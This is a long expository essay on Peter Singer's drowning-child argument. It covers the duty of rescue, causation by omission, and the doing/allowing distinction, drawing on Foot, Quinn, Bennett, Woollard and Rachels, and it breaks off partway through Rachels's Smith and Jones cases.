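# The drowning child and the duty to rescue: what people owe to those whose danger they did not cause

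## What is the drowning-child argument?

In moral philosophy, the drowning-child argument concerns what well-off people owe to strangers whose lives are in danger. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer published it in 1972 in a paper on famine relief. He imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy and he did nothing to put the child there. Singer argued that people with money to spare are in much the same position towards people dying of hunger and disease abroad, and that they do wrong if they keep the money.

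Philosophers have since made the scene their standard example of a duty of rescue, which is a duty to save someone from serious and immediate danger when one can do so with little sacrifice. The duty is puzzling because people are usually responsible for what they have done, and the passer-by did nothing to endanger the child. The example therefore raises the questions of why the passer-by must help, how far the duty extends in distance, money and the number of people to save, and whether a whole society can have such a duty towards people threatened by a future danger.

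### The textbook case

Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* (2009, revised 2019) opens with the fullest version of the story. Someone on the way to work passes a knee-deep pond and sees a toddler flailing in the water, with no parent or babysitter in sight. Wading in is easy and safe, but it will ruin a new pair of shoes, muddy a suit and make the rescuer late. When Singer asks his students about the shoes, they dismiss the question.

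The drowning child is the standard example of rescue, and eight of its features matter to the debate. Most are so natural that readers assume them without noticing.

- The passer-by is innocent of the danger, and neither pushed the child in nor had charge of her.
- The passer-by is near enough to see the child and reach her on foot.
- Nobody else is there to help.
- Help is sure to succeed.
- Help costs little: some clothes and an hour or two of work.
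- The call for help comes once. Nobody expects to find another child in the pond tomorrow.
- The victim is known, in the sense that one can point to her. She is not some unidentified person among thousands at risk.
- She is already in danger, and will die within minutes if no one acts.

People agree that they should save the drowning child, but this agreement is a poor guide to what they will do in a real emergency. Singer recalls a 2011 incident in Foshan, China, in which a security camera recorded 18 people walking or cycling past a two-year-old girl after a van had knocked her down. A street cleaner finally raised the alarm, but it was too late to save her.

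### Duties, and what an imagined case can test

A negative duty is a duty to refrain from something, such as pushing a stranger under water, while a positive duty is a duty to act. The passer-by who walks on has broken no negative duty, so if walking on is wrong, people must have at least one positive duty towards strangers. Some philosophers do not accept that people have any such duty.

Philosophers call an act supererogatory when it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Running into a burning house to save a stranger is a common example. Most people consider wading into the pond a duty and giving to famine relief supererogatory. Singer aimed to show that giving to famine relief is also a duty.

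Where the line should run depends partly on one's general theory of right and wrong. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. In utilitarianism, its best-known form, results are judged by the happiness and suffering they contain. Singer is a utilitarian. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when the results would be better. They usually also hold that people may sometimes pursue their own projects when they could do more good elsewhere. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. All of them can agree that a passer-by should pull the child out of the pond, though for different reasons.

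In moral philosophy, an intuition is a judgement about a case that a person makes directly, without working it out from a theory. Philosophers invent cases to collect such judgements under controlled conditions. If a theory implies that one may let the child drown, and hardly anyone can believe that, that is a serious problem for the theory. If two cases differ in only one feature and the judgement changes, the feature may matter morally, or people may be reacting to something that only seems to matter. The method is weaker when the case is bizarre, because people formed their judgements in ordinary life. David Edmonds, a philosopher and broadcaster, pointed out in an article for the John Templeton Foundation that this objection does not apply to the pond case. Children do drown, and there is nothing strange about passing one who is in trouble.

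### Singer's paper of 1972

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) begins with the crisis in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into destitute refugees. Most of them had already spent more than six months in camps. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, or about £52 each. By November 1971, when Singer was writing, all donors together had given about £65 million, 14 per cent of what was needed. Britain had given £14.75 million, more than most countries. It had also committed over £275 million to developing Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, and its share of the cost was forecast to reach £440 million. Singer inferred that the British government valued the aircraft more than thirty times as highly as the refugees' lives. The ratio is in fact just under thirty using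 the forecast, and just under nineteen using the money already committed. The comparison is a crude measure of what a government values, but it does show that the money was available.

India then went to war so that the refugees could go home. Singer noted this in a footnote but did not change his argument, because it did not depend on the situation in Bengal.

The argument rests on a general principle, which Singer stated in a strong and a moderate version. Under the strong version, we ought to prevent something bad from happening if we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". Under the moderate version, we ought to prevent something "very bad" if we can do so without sacrificing "anything morally significant". Singer thought the strong version correct. He offered the moderate one because he did not see how anyone could deny it, and because even that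 version would require a great change in how people live.

Neither principle presupposes consequentialism. Both concern preventing what is bad, not producing what is good. Singer also explained that a sacrifice of comparable importance could include doing something wrong in itself, so a deontologist can accept the strong principle without concluding that one may kill one person to save two. The *Study Guide* to Singer's paper in an online textbook on utilitarianism sensibly suggests that by "morally significant" he meant interests of real weight, such as giving one's child a good life, as opposed to designer clothes. If every small pleasure were significant, the moderate principle would never require anything.

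One person's budget can illustrate the difference between the two principles. Suppose a teacher brings home £30,000 a year. She spends £20,000 on staying housed, fed, warm and fit for work, and £4,000 on taxis, drinks and clothes that she hardly wears. The remaining £6,000 goes on cello lessons, a yearly visit to her brother abroad and savings towards a flat. Under the moderate principle she must give away the £4,000, but she may keep the £6,000 if music, family and a home of her own are morally significant, which they surely are. Under the strong principle she must compare each item with the death or illness that the money could prevent. The lessons, visits and savings all matter less than that, so she must give away the £6,000 too, and then cut into the £20,000 by renting a smaller room and buying cheaper food. She may stop only at what Singer called the level of marginal utility, where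 giving more would cause her as much suffering as it relieved. He admitted that this would leave a giver very near the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee.

There is a separate dispute about how much a rescuer must give up when more victims are always waiting. But Singer wrote that if people acted on even the moderate principle, the consumer society would slow down and might disappear.

### Does the conclusion follow?

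Singer did not number his premises in 1972. With the moderate principle in place, and one obvious fact written in, they come to this:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. People are suffering and dying from these lacks.
3. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to prevent it.
4. By giving to relief funds, well-off people can prevent some of this suffering and death without sacrificing anything morally significant.
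5. Therefore, well-off people ought to give to relief funds.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Singer's critics have mostly accepted that his argument is valid. Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, did so and attacked the principle instead. Luczak (2025), in *Rethinking Singer*, examined every version that Singer has published and denied that any valid one concludes that people have a duty to donate. His main reason is that giving money is only one way to prevent suffering. A person could also volunteer, give blood, campaign for better trade policy or go and help in person, so all four premises might be true of someone who ought to help but has no duty to give money. The premises imply only that well-off people ought to prevent some of the suffering. Luczak notes that Singer drew a conclusion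 of that kind in *Practical Ethics* (1979), and that the argument there is valid once one adds the premise that extreme poverty exists.

Luczak repairs the argument by adding the premise that one ought to help in the most effective way. He then rejects this version because a person who has built her life around, say, reforming unjust institutions would have to drop that work whenever a donation did more good.

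A weaker premise can close most of this gap. Singer's principle applies to each preventable evil separately. Someone who has spent the weekend campaigning still has money in the bank that could prevent a death the campaign will not. If we add only that she can prevent some deaths by giving and in no other way, then she ought to give, and we need not claim that giving is the best possible use of her life. Luczak's point still holds for people whose other efforts already use up everything they could spare, but it has little force for anyone else. The argument then rests mainly on premise 3, which is a moral claim, and premise 4, which depends on whether aid works.

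### Distance, numbers and charity

Singer warned that premise 3 is less harmless than the pond case makes it look, because it leaves out two things that people normally take into account.

Singer held that distance does not change the duty to help. A neighbour's child ten yards away and an unknown Bengali on the other side of the world have the same claim on him if he can help both. He argued that anyone who accepts impartiality or equality cannot discount people just because they are far away. He allowed that nearness might once have mattered indirectly, since people can more easily judge what a neighbour needs and provide it. But by the time he wrote, relief organisations had trained observers on the spot who could direct aid to a refugee almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on the same street. Singer gave distance only one paragraph, and later philosophers have disputed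 his view at much greater length.

Singer also argued that a person's duty to help is no weaker when other people could help. He asked whether he would have less of a duty to save the child if he saw others, no further from the pond than himself, who had noticed her and were doing nothing. He thought the answer was obviously no. He did take seriously one argument against this view. Suppose that £5 from everyone in a certain position would be enough to care for all the refugees. No one in that position has reason to give more than the others, so it seems that no one need give more than £5. Singer replied that £5 each would be enough only if everyone gave, and not everyone does. A person who knows that others are not giving also knows that a second £5 from her will prevent further suffering.

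If everyone gives to the limit at once, each assuming that the others will give nothing, they will raise more than is needed and some of their sacrifice will be pointless. Singer answered that this can happen only when people are mistaken about what others are doing. On his view, each person's duty shrinks when others have given or will predictably give, because less remains to be done, but the number of people who could help does not affect it.

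Singer concluded from this that giving to famine relief is a duty. People generally treat it as charity, thanking those who give and not blaming those who buy new clothes to look well dressed. Singer said that such a buyer does something wrong, because she could wear her old clothes and give the money to keep another person from starving. He still left room for supererogatory acts, which are good but not required, and making happy people happier might be one of them.

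Singer expected the objection that his conclusion departs too far from how people ordinarily judge, and he borrowed an explanation of those judgements from the philosopher J. O. Urmson. A society treats the rules against killing and stealing as strict because it cannot hold together unless its members follow them, but it can get along well without helping outsiders. Singer said this may explain the usual line between duty and charity but does not justify it. Urmson and, before him, Henry Sidgwick had also worried that if a moral code asks too much, people will stop obeying any of it. Singer thought the risk remote and worth running, and argued that what people find realistic depends heavily on what others around them do and expect. To show that his conclusion had once been respectable, he also quoted Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a man has in superabundance belongs by natural right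 to the poor.

Singer also replied, more bluntly, that common moral opinion does not affect whether his conclusion is sound, since he never set out to describe that opinion. But if ordinary judgement cannot count against his principle, it is hard to see how ordinary judgement about the pond could support it.

### Is the pond evidence for the principle?

Singer's 1972 paper "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" describes the drowning child in two sentences. The example comes after the principle, and Singer introduces it as "an application of this principle". Taken literally, this wording implies that the principle is plausible on its own and the example only shows how it works.

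*The Life You Can Save* reverses the order, opening its first chapter with the pond and giving the numbered argument a chapter later. In the new wording, the sacrifice that releases a person from the duty is one "nearly as important" rather than one "of comparable moral importance", and "wrong not to" replaces "ought". The numbered argument contains no moderate alternative. Its third premise referred to "aid agencies" in 2009 and "effective charities" in 2019. Singer says in the book that stories like the pond reveal an intuitive belief in helping, but that the case for giving should not "rest solely" on intuitions because they are not always reliable. He then again calls the drowning child an application of the argument. The later Singer therefore seems to want the intuition and the argument to support each other.

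Singer's readers have mostly taken the pond as the foundation of his argument. Koltonski, a philosopher who defends a very demanding duty of aid, describes Singer as starting from secure convictions about rescue, with the pond as the example. Arneson, in *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?*, says that Singer proposed the principle to capture the intuition about the pond. There is a good reason to read him this way. The example is far more convincing than the principle, as Sinclair observes in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, so an argument that relied on the principle alone would be weaker.

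The pond case is strong evidence for some positive duty towards strangers, but weak evidence for a duty as wide as Singer's. The verdict that one must wade in follows from the strong principle, but also from the moderate principle, from consequentialism, and from a much narrower rule that people must save those they come across in an emergency. The case therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these over the others. It does count against the view that people have only negative duties. On that view, as the *Study Guide* puts it, the passer-by could sit down with a bag of popcorn and watch the child drown, and do nothing wrong. Very few people can accept that.

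Timmerman makes a related point that readers assume drowning children are rare. They are therefore agreeing to one sacrifice, not a lifetime of them, and can consistently do so while rejecting the principle. He also considers a defence open to Singer, who distrusts intuitions about particular cases and may be using the pond only to remind readers of what they already believe. Timmerman accepts that this is a fair way to argue, but adds that it is equally fair to remind readers of cases in which they believe something else.

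Even the modest claim that the pond is an application of the strong principle needs a hidden assumption. If the passer-by is wearing a suit that could be sold to raise enough for charity to save several children abroad, wading in sacrifices those children. That is a loss of comparable importance, so the strong principle no longer requires the rescue. Markoč (2020), in *Draining the pond*, concludes that Singer's defence is self-defeating because, under the principle, people should leave the child in front of them whenever doing so would let them save more children elsewhere. A thorough consequentialist can accept that result, and Markoč allows that Singer could start from consequentialism instead, but Singer would then lose the readers whom the pond was meant to persuade.

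Some philosophers have responded by dropping the principle and arguing from the drowning-child case instead. Peter Unger did more or less this in *Living High and Letting Die*, and Theron Pummer does it in *The Rules of Rescue*. As Sinclair describes the method, one starts from a rescue that everybody thinks obligatory and changes one feature at a time, such as the distance or the presence of other people, until the case resembles giving to charity. If the verdict never changes, giving to charity is obligatory too. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to name the feature that makes the difference.

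### Mencius, and the later career of the pond

The image is much older than Singer. Mencius, a Confucian philosopher who lived around 300 BCE, asked his readers to imagine suddenly seeing a child about to fall into a well. He said anyone would feel alarm and compassion, without seeking any advantage. A post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom compares the two arguments. Mencius wanted to show that human beings are naturally inclined to be good, so he found this reaction reassuring. Singer finds it troubling, because people who have it at the pond do not act on it when they read about a famine.

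Mencius could be as severe as Singer, though. In a passage that Singer quotes, Mencius tells King Hui of Liang that people are starving on the roads while the royal granaries stay shut. The king blames the bad year, and Mencius compares him to a man who stabs someone and blames the weapon. This is a stronger charge than anything in the pond case, but it is made against a ruler, who, unlike a passer-by, has an office and a public store of grain.

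Edmonds's *Death in a Shallow Pond* (2025) is a history of Singer's version. In an article for the John Templeton Foundation, Edmonds reports that the lake at Worcester College, Oxford, may have given Singer the idea, and that Singer had been following the refugees' plight in the *Sunday Times*. Ronald Dworkin, a legal scholar and a colleague of Singer's at University College, sat on the board of a new journal, *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, and asked Singer for an article. The pond example took decades to reach people outside philosophy. Edmonds thinks that Singer did not need it to make his point, but that without it the paper might well have been forgotten, like most others. According to The Tablet's *Should you save a child in danger?* (2026), Singer is now asked about it so often that he compares himself to the Rolling Stones, whose fans want "Satisfaction" at every concert.

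Edmonds also told the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2026) that the pond inspired effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give at least a tenth of their income and to choose charities by how much good they do. In a hostile review, *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, Neri complains that Edmonds never asks why so many children are drowning. Giving What We Can, whose founders credit Singer's essay, reports on its page *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* that 11,189 people have pledged the tenth. The teacher with £30,000 a year would give £3,000, less than even the moderate principle requires of her. Singer has come to accept lower standards like this. Asked in The Nation's *Back Talk* when one may stop giving, he said that he still felt drawn to his original argument, on which one gives until no luxuries are left, but that setting this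 as the standard would achieve much less. In 1972 he had already distinguished what it is useful to require of other people from what one ought to do oneself.

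## Does someone who lets a child drown cause the death?

Someone who holds a child's head under water kills her, while a passer-by who sees her floundering in a pond and walks on seems only to let her die. Philosophers say that the killer does harm, because he brings it about, and that the passer-by allows harm, because he fails to prevent it when he could. Whether this difference matters morally is a separate question, and it is hard to answer without knowing what distinguishes doing harm from allowing it.

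The distinction between causing a death and allowing it also affects why a passer-by must rescue the child. If walking past caused the death, it might violate a negative duty not to harm, and we wouldn't need a positive duty to help to explain why it is wrong.

### Too many causes

The usual accounts of causation count letting a child drown as a cause of her death, although it is natural to think that people who allow harm merely fail to stop it. On the simple counterfactual test, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. The child would have lived if the passer-by had waded in, so his failure to do so is a cause of her death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that John Mackie's rival account has the same result. For Mackie, a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together are enough for the effect. The child has fallen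 in, she cannot get up, and nobody comes. Together these conditions are enough to drown her, but the first two alone are not.

On some accounts of causation, a cause must pass energy or momentum to its effect. The passer-by passes nothing to the child, so on these accounts he does not cause the death. That would not clear him of responsibility, though. People who let their houseplants die are responsible for it, and if they did not cause it, then people can be responsible for things they did not cause.

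The counterfactual test is too permissive because it counts everyone's failure to rescue the child as a cause of the death. If a dentist in Lima had waded into the pond, the child would have lived, so her omission counts too. Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, gives the example of Flora, who usually waters her neighbour's orchids but stops, and the orchids die. Flora's omission passes the test, but so does everyone else's. The test even makes the absence of a hungry koala a cause of a geranium's survival. Bernstein, in *Omissions as Possibilities*, calls this the problem of profligate omissions. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, presents it as a dilemma: either omissions never cause anything, or they cause far more than anyone believes.

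A popular reply is that an omission is a cause only if someone failed to do what was expected. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré held that the omission must be abnormal, as Flora's is. But an owner who ignores his dog's eye infection causes the dog to go blind even if he has always neglected it. Beebee therefore considers a wider definition, on which the omission must either be unusual or violate a moral, legal or other norm.

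It is harder than it looks to say which norms count. McGrath shows that moral duties are too few. An alarm clock that fails to ring can make its owner late, and a hit man who fails to shoot his target is one cause of the target's boarding a plane, though he had no duty to shoot. Nor will it do to ask what one could reasonably expect. Suppose Larry promises to water a plant, means to let it die, and fakes evidence that Iris will water it. It is then reasonable to expect Iris to do it, yet Larry's failure kills the plant and hers does not. McGrath settles on what is *supposed* to happen by some standard in force, as hearts are supposed to pump blood and people are supposed to keep promises. An omission causes a harm if the omitted act would have prevented it and it would have been normal, in this sense, for such an act to do so. (A longer version covers harms further down the chain.)

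*Cause by Omission and Norm* reports experiments supporting the view that norms explain why people pick out one omission as a cause and not another. But *Absence and Abnormality* argues against the claim that only abnormal absences are causes. It offers as counterexamples some mechanisms that work by preventing something that would itself have prevented the effect.

The appeal to norms gives the answer most people want about the pond, that the passer-by's failure to act is a cause of the death and the dentist's is not, because people are supposed to pull drowning children out. But this answer assumes a duty to rescue. If the passer-by's failure causes the death only because he ought to have waded in, then its causing the death cannot explain why he ought to have done so. And if the only standard were what people usually do, then in a town where everybody walks past drowning children, walking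 past would not cause their deaths. Beebee objects more generally that what caused a death should not depend on whose standards one applies.

Bernstein tries to do without norms by asking how much would have had to be different for the omitted act to take place. Very little would have had to change for the passer-by to wade in, and a great deal for the dentist. This works well when people differ in knowledge or physical ability. A bystander who knows how to help a choking man and does nothing is responsible for his death, but one who does not know how, or cannot move, is not. It works less well when people differ in character. A racist who would never help a man of the victim's race is as responsible as a merely negligent bystander, although his helping was a more remote possibility. Bernstein accepts that in such cases a person's responsibility does not match how remote the possibility of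 helping was.

Beebee's own view is that omissions cause nothing but can still explain events. On this view, "The child drowned because the passer-by did not wade in" is true because it gives information about what would have happened if he had. McGrath objected to an earlier version of this view that a stranger's failure to water a plant would then explain its death, as would the failure of the man who had promised to water it. Beebee accepts that both explanations are true, but adds that only the one about the man who promised is useful for deciding whom to blame.

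So causation alone does not draw the line between the passer-by and the killer. On some accounts, both cause the death. On others, only an appeal to a norm separates them. On still others, the passer-by is not a cause, and why he is still responsible must be explained some other way. Most philosophers who write about doing and allowing therefore grant that both people are relevant to the death, and look for a difference in *how* they are relevant.

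### Would it have happened without him?

One proposal is that a person allows a harm if it would have happened even if he had never existed, and does the harm otherwise. The child in the pond would have drowned even if the passer-by had never been born, so on this test he allows her death. A child whose head someone holds underwater would have lived if that person had never existed, so that person kills her.

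Shelly Kagan, who thinks the distinction between killing and letting die is indefensible, proposed this test in order to refute it. A king's youngest son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now the King, for food. The King refuses and the brother starves. If the King had never existed, the younger brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. Under the test, then, the King killed his brother, although he only let him die.

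Another possible test is that someone causes a death, rather than merely allowing it, only if the victim would have lived had that person been absent. Frances Howard-Snyder replied with the example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. On this test, Franz merely allowed the man's death, which is absurd. It does not help to consider instead whether the victim would have lived if the agent had behaved differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kagan's argument, the distinction between causing and allowing then disappears, because the drowning child would also have lived if the passer-by had behaved differently.

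Fiona Woollard argues in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that these tests wrongly assume that a person who does or allows harm must make the difference to whether it happens. Someone who kills is still a killer even if another person would otherwise have killed the victim. She suggests applying the test to the fact about the agent's behaviour instead of to the death. If Franz had never existed, it would not be true that he tortured anybody, but if the passer-by had never existed, it would still be true that he did not wade in. Used this way, the test may help to distinguish actions from inactions, though it cannot distinguish doing from allowing.

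### Foot's harmful sequences

The modern debate goes back to *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. In a later essay, *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot begins with the way coroners talk about what a person died *of*, meaning the particular sequence of events that led to the death. In her special sense, someone is the agent of a harm if he starts the sequence or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped. He merely allows the harm if he refrains from preventing it, or if he enables it by removing a barrier that would have stopped a harm already under way.

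The passer-by neither started the child's drowning nor keeps it going, but he refrains from preventing it. For Foot, the line between doing and allowing is different from the line between acting and not acting. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than letting it be spoiled, while turning off a respirator may be only letting someone die. Foot adds that a respirator that had to be switched on again every morning would raise the same moral problems as the ones we have. She also admits that one cannot always pick out a single sequence of events that leads to a death. For example, if a man sets off into the desert after one enemy has bored a hole in his water barrel and another has filled it with brine, it is unclear which act causes his death.

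Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, raised a harder case. A helpful man usually stokes his aged neighbour's furnace before the fuel runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man has let his neighbour die, but it seems odd to say that a threat to the neighbour was already under way before the man left. Samuel Rickless, who defends Foot, replies that there was such a threat, made up of the worsening weather and the neighbour's vulnerability to cold.

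Woollard thinks the timing doesn't matter. If you know that a boulder is going to crush a man trapped on a hillside, and you drive past, you let him die whether the boulder is already rolling or comes down hours later. What matters is that the sequence is independent of you, but it is hard to say what "independent" means. It cannot mean that you had no influence on whether he died, because you could have freed him, just as the passer-by could have pulled the child out. Foot's account classes the pond case correctly, but it relies on an idea of independence that it doesn't explain.

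### Action, inaction and the number of ways to move

Quinn's own account is that a person does harm if his *most direct* contribution to it is an action, and allows it if his most direct contribution is an inaction. Suppose the passer-by hurries off to a meeting. Hurrying is an action, but it helps to explain the death only because it explains why he did not wade in. His most direct contribution is therefore an inaction, so he allows the death. The account also handles Franz's case, because torturing someone is an action even if someone else is waiting to take over.

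Quinn makes an exception for objects that do a person's will. You are on a train to rescue some people from drowning, and you see a man tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach the people who are drowning. Quinn holds that you kill the man, since the train acts for you. If you had left the train running for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have let him die.

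The main objection is that Quinn never says what makes something an action. Jonathan Bennett, another critic of the distinction, asked why failing to help does not count as one. We can describe pushing a boulder as *not* leaving it where it was. Bennett wanted a test that did not depend on the choice of words. On his test, a person allows a harm if most of the ways he could have moved his body at the time would have led to it, and does the harm if most of them would not. The passer-by could have walked on, sat down or hopped, and the child would still have drowned. Only a narrow range of movements would have saved her, so he allowed her death. If someone had been holding her under, almost any other movement of his would have let her come up, so he would have done the harm.

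Quinn answered with two cases in which Henry has to decide whether to move.

- In one, dust is settling on a tiny electric circuit. If Henry keeps perfectly still, it will close the circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Any movement at all will keep the dust from settling.
- In the other, a motion detector is wired to the bomb. Any movement at all will kill Bill, and only keeping still will save him.

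On Bennett's account, Henry kills Bill in the case where he sits still while the dust settles, and merely lets Bill die in the case where he waves an arm at the detector. Most people would say the opposite in both cases.

Bennett replied that keeping still can be a way of killing. Suppose you find yourself sitting on someone's chest, and she will suffocate unless you move. He thought we misjudge the dust case because it takes such a contrived setup to make stillness deadly that we fall back on the rule of thumb that moving is doing and staying still is allowing. The chest example refutes the slogan that you cannot do anything by doing nothing, but it makes it no easier to believe that waving an arm at a motion detector is letting Bill die.

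Howard-Snyder raises the other standing objection. An assassin called Sassan is about to shoot Victor, and a second assassin, Baxter, will do it if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could turn his gun on Baxter, but he shoots Victor dead instead. Since nearly everything else Sassan might have done would also have ended with Victor dead, Bennett's count makes this a case of letting die. Bennett suggested that perhaps most of the alternatives would have had Victor dying a little later. Howard-Snyder replied that one can set up the case so that Baxter would have killed him at exactly the same moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describe a better repair by Woollard, which is to ask whether most of the ways the agent could have moved would have left the relevant fact about his behaviour true. Most of the ways Sassan could have moved would have made it false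 that he shot Victor. This repair handles Sassan's case but, as far as I can see, not Henry's.

### Woollard's substantial facts

In *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), Woollard tries to explain what belongs to one of Foot's sequences. Her account uses what she calls substantial facts, which are either positive facts, telling us what is the case, or negative facts that go against what people normally take for granted. A person does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts runs from his behaviour to the harm, and allows it if the chain has a gap.

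Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, explains Woollard's distinction through her three cases about a car on a slope above a cliff, with someone inside. If you push the car and it rolls over the edge and hits the ground, you do harm, because every step is a positive fact. If the car is already rolling and you fail to put a rock in its way, you allow harm, because you are relevant only through the absence of a rock, which is a negative fact and not a surprising one. If you remove a rock that is already in the way, the removal is a positive fact, but it matters only through the absence of a rock, so you again allow harm. But if that rock belongs to the victim, Woollard treats its absence as part of the sequence, so you do harm by removing it.

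In the pond case, this account implies that the passer-by allows the death, even though walking past a drowning child goes very much against what people take for granted. The chain breaks at the next link, the absence of a rescuer in the water, because ponds do not normally have rescuers standing in them.

Blair objects to Woollard's appeal to what people take for granted. Woollard says that someone who sucks the oxygen out of a room kills the person inside, because we expect air to contain oxygen. But in a war zone where bombs have done this for years, nobody is surprised when the oxygen is gone, and the bomber still kills. Blair also notes that a stabbing kills through an absence, since blood stops flowing to the brain. If stabbings were common enough, Woollard's account might imply that they only let people die. Woollard might do well to borrow McGrath's sense of "normal", which covers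 what is supposed to happen even if it rarely does. Tadpoles are supposed to become frogs, though most get eaten first, and hearts are supposed to pump blood, however common stabbings are.

### Taking away the net

The accounts disagree most sharply about people who act, but whose action only removes something that was protecting the victim. Three cases come up again and again:

- **Burning Building.** Someone jumps from a burning building. A firefighter has put a self-standing net underneath, but the jumper's enemy whips it away and the jumper dies.
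- **Hospital.** A doctor has just put a patient on a respirator. Five more arrive who will die without it, and she unplugs the first patient to save them.
- **Impoverished Village.** A man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of his income to save the lives of people in a remote village. He phones to stop it.

The enemy seems to kill, while the doctor and the man on the phone seem only to let people die, yet all three remove a barrier. Such cases can't be dismissed as oddities because, as Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out, pulling the trigger of many guns also fires the bullet by removing a barrier.

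The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the responses into four groups. Quinn and Bennett class every removal as doing harm, because the victim dies as a result of something the agent did. They have to explain why the phone call seems to be a case of allowing harm. Rickless classes every removal as allowing harm, which is also how most readers understand Foot, and he has to explain why the enemy seems to do harm. He says the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. If a passer-by without malice moved the net to catch five other people, he argues, we should see that the passer-by merely allows the jumper to die.

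Jeff McMahan and Woollard hold that removing a barrier to harm sometimes counts as doing harm and sometimes as merely allowing it. On McMahan's view, it merely allows harm if the agent provided the barrier himself and the barrier either needs continuing support or is not yet working. The enemy did not provide the net, so he kills. The doctor provided the respirator, which needs continuing support, so she lets her patient die. The man on the phone would be providing the money, which has not yet reached anybody, so he also merely allows harm. A firefighter who moves her own net to catch other people lets the jumper die, since the net has not yet caught him.

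Woollard answers the point about malice with a pair of cases in which the motive stays the same. A man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. He kills the jumper if he takes a net that belongs to the jumper, but if the net is his own, he only refuses to let the jumper use it. The contrast is persuasive, and it suggests that whether he kills depends on whose net it is. But she also mentions a man who takes back his own net only because the heat might damage its expensive frame. Many people would call that murder, though few would say the same of a man who refused to put the net there in the first place. She explains this by saying that our judgements also respond to a separate distinction between action and inaction.

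Others conclude that removals belong in a category of their own, which Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call enabling harm. Foot treated enabling as a kind of allowing, but they place it between doing and allowing. An enabler's action is relevant to the harm, but no complete causal process connects the two. Barry and Øverland think that people must accept greater burdens to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and greater burdens still to avoid doing it. With Matthew Lindauer, they have also argued from experiments that ordinary people treat enabling as distinct. A separate category would explain the case of the man with the expensive net rather well. It helps less with the enemy and the man on the phone, because both count as enablers but only one seems to be a murderer. Matthew Hanser and Timothy Hall, who defend third categories of their own, deal with this by asking who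 had a right to the net or the money.

None of these disputes affects the textbook case. The passer-by does not start the threat to the child, keep it going or take anything away from her. She would have drowned if he had never existed, and only a few of the movements open to him would have saved her. Foot, Quinn, Bennett, McMahan and Woollard would all say that he allows her death rather than bringing it about. Their agreement is weak evidence for any one account, since philosophers built the accounts to fit cases like this one, but it is better evidence that the case is clear. It would not be clear if he had moved a plank she was about to grab, or if he had pushed her in an hour earlier and now stood by. As it is, he is relevant to her death only because he could have prevented it, so a duty not to do harm cannot require him to wade in.

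## Is letting a child drown as bad as drowning one?

The passer-by who walks on allows the child's death without bringing it about. Most people think he behaves less badly than someone who holds a child's head under water. That judgement rests on what philosophers call the doctrine of doing and allowing, the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. Consequentialists usually reject it, because the child dies in both cases.

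Two cases in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* show the doctrine's appeal. You are a mountain rescue worker driving two badly injured men to hospital, and you pass Charlie, who is trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, your two passengers will die. Surely you may drive on. Now suppose the boulder is blocking the road, and you can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it down onto Charlie. In both cases, if you get to the hospital in time, two men live and one dies, yet pushing the boulder seems wrong. Woollard thinks that anyone who denies the doctrine must drastically revise ordinary morality. They must accept either that we may kill to protect our own projects, since we may let people die to protect them, or that we must keep sacrificing those projects to save other people's lives.

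### Smith and Jones

The best-known argument against the doctrine also involves a drowning child, this time in a bath. The American philosopher James Rachels made it in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975), which he wrote for doctors. The American Medical Association had condemned mercy killing in 1973 while accepting that doctors may sometimes stop treatment and let a patient die. Rachels thought this policy cruel, because a patient may suffer longer when doctors withdraw treatment than when they give a lethal injection. He believed the policy rested on the idea that killing is in itself worse than letting die, and he tested that idea with two cases meant to differ only in that one was a killing and the other a letting die.

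Smith will inherit a lot of money if his six-year-old cousin dies. One evening he sneaks into the bathroom, drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has just as much to gain from the death of his own six-year-old cousin and sneaks in with the same plan, but as he enters, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands and watches, ready to push the boy's head back under if he has to, but the boy drowns on his own.

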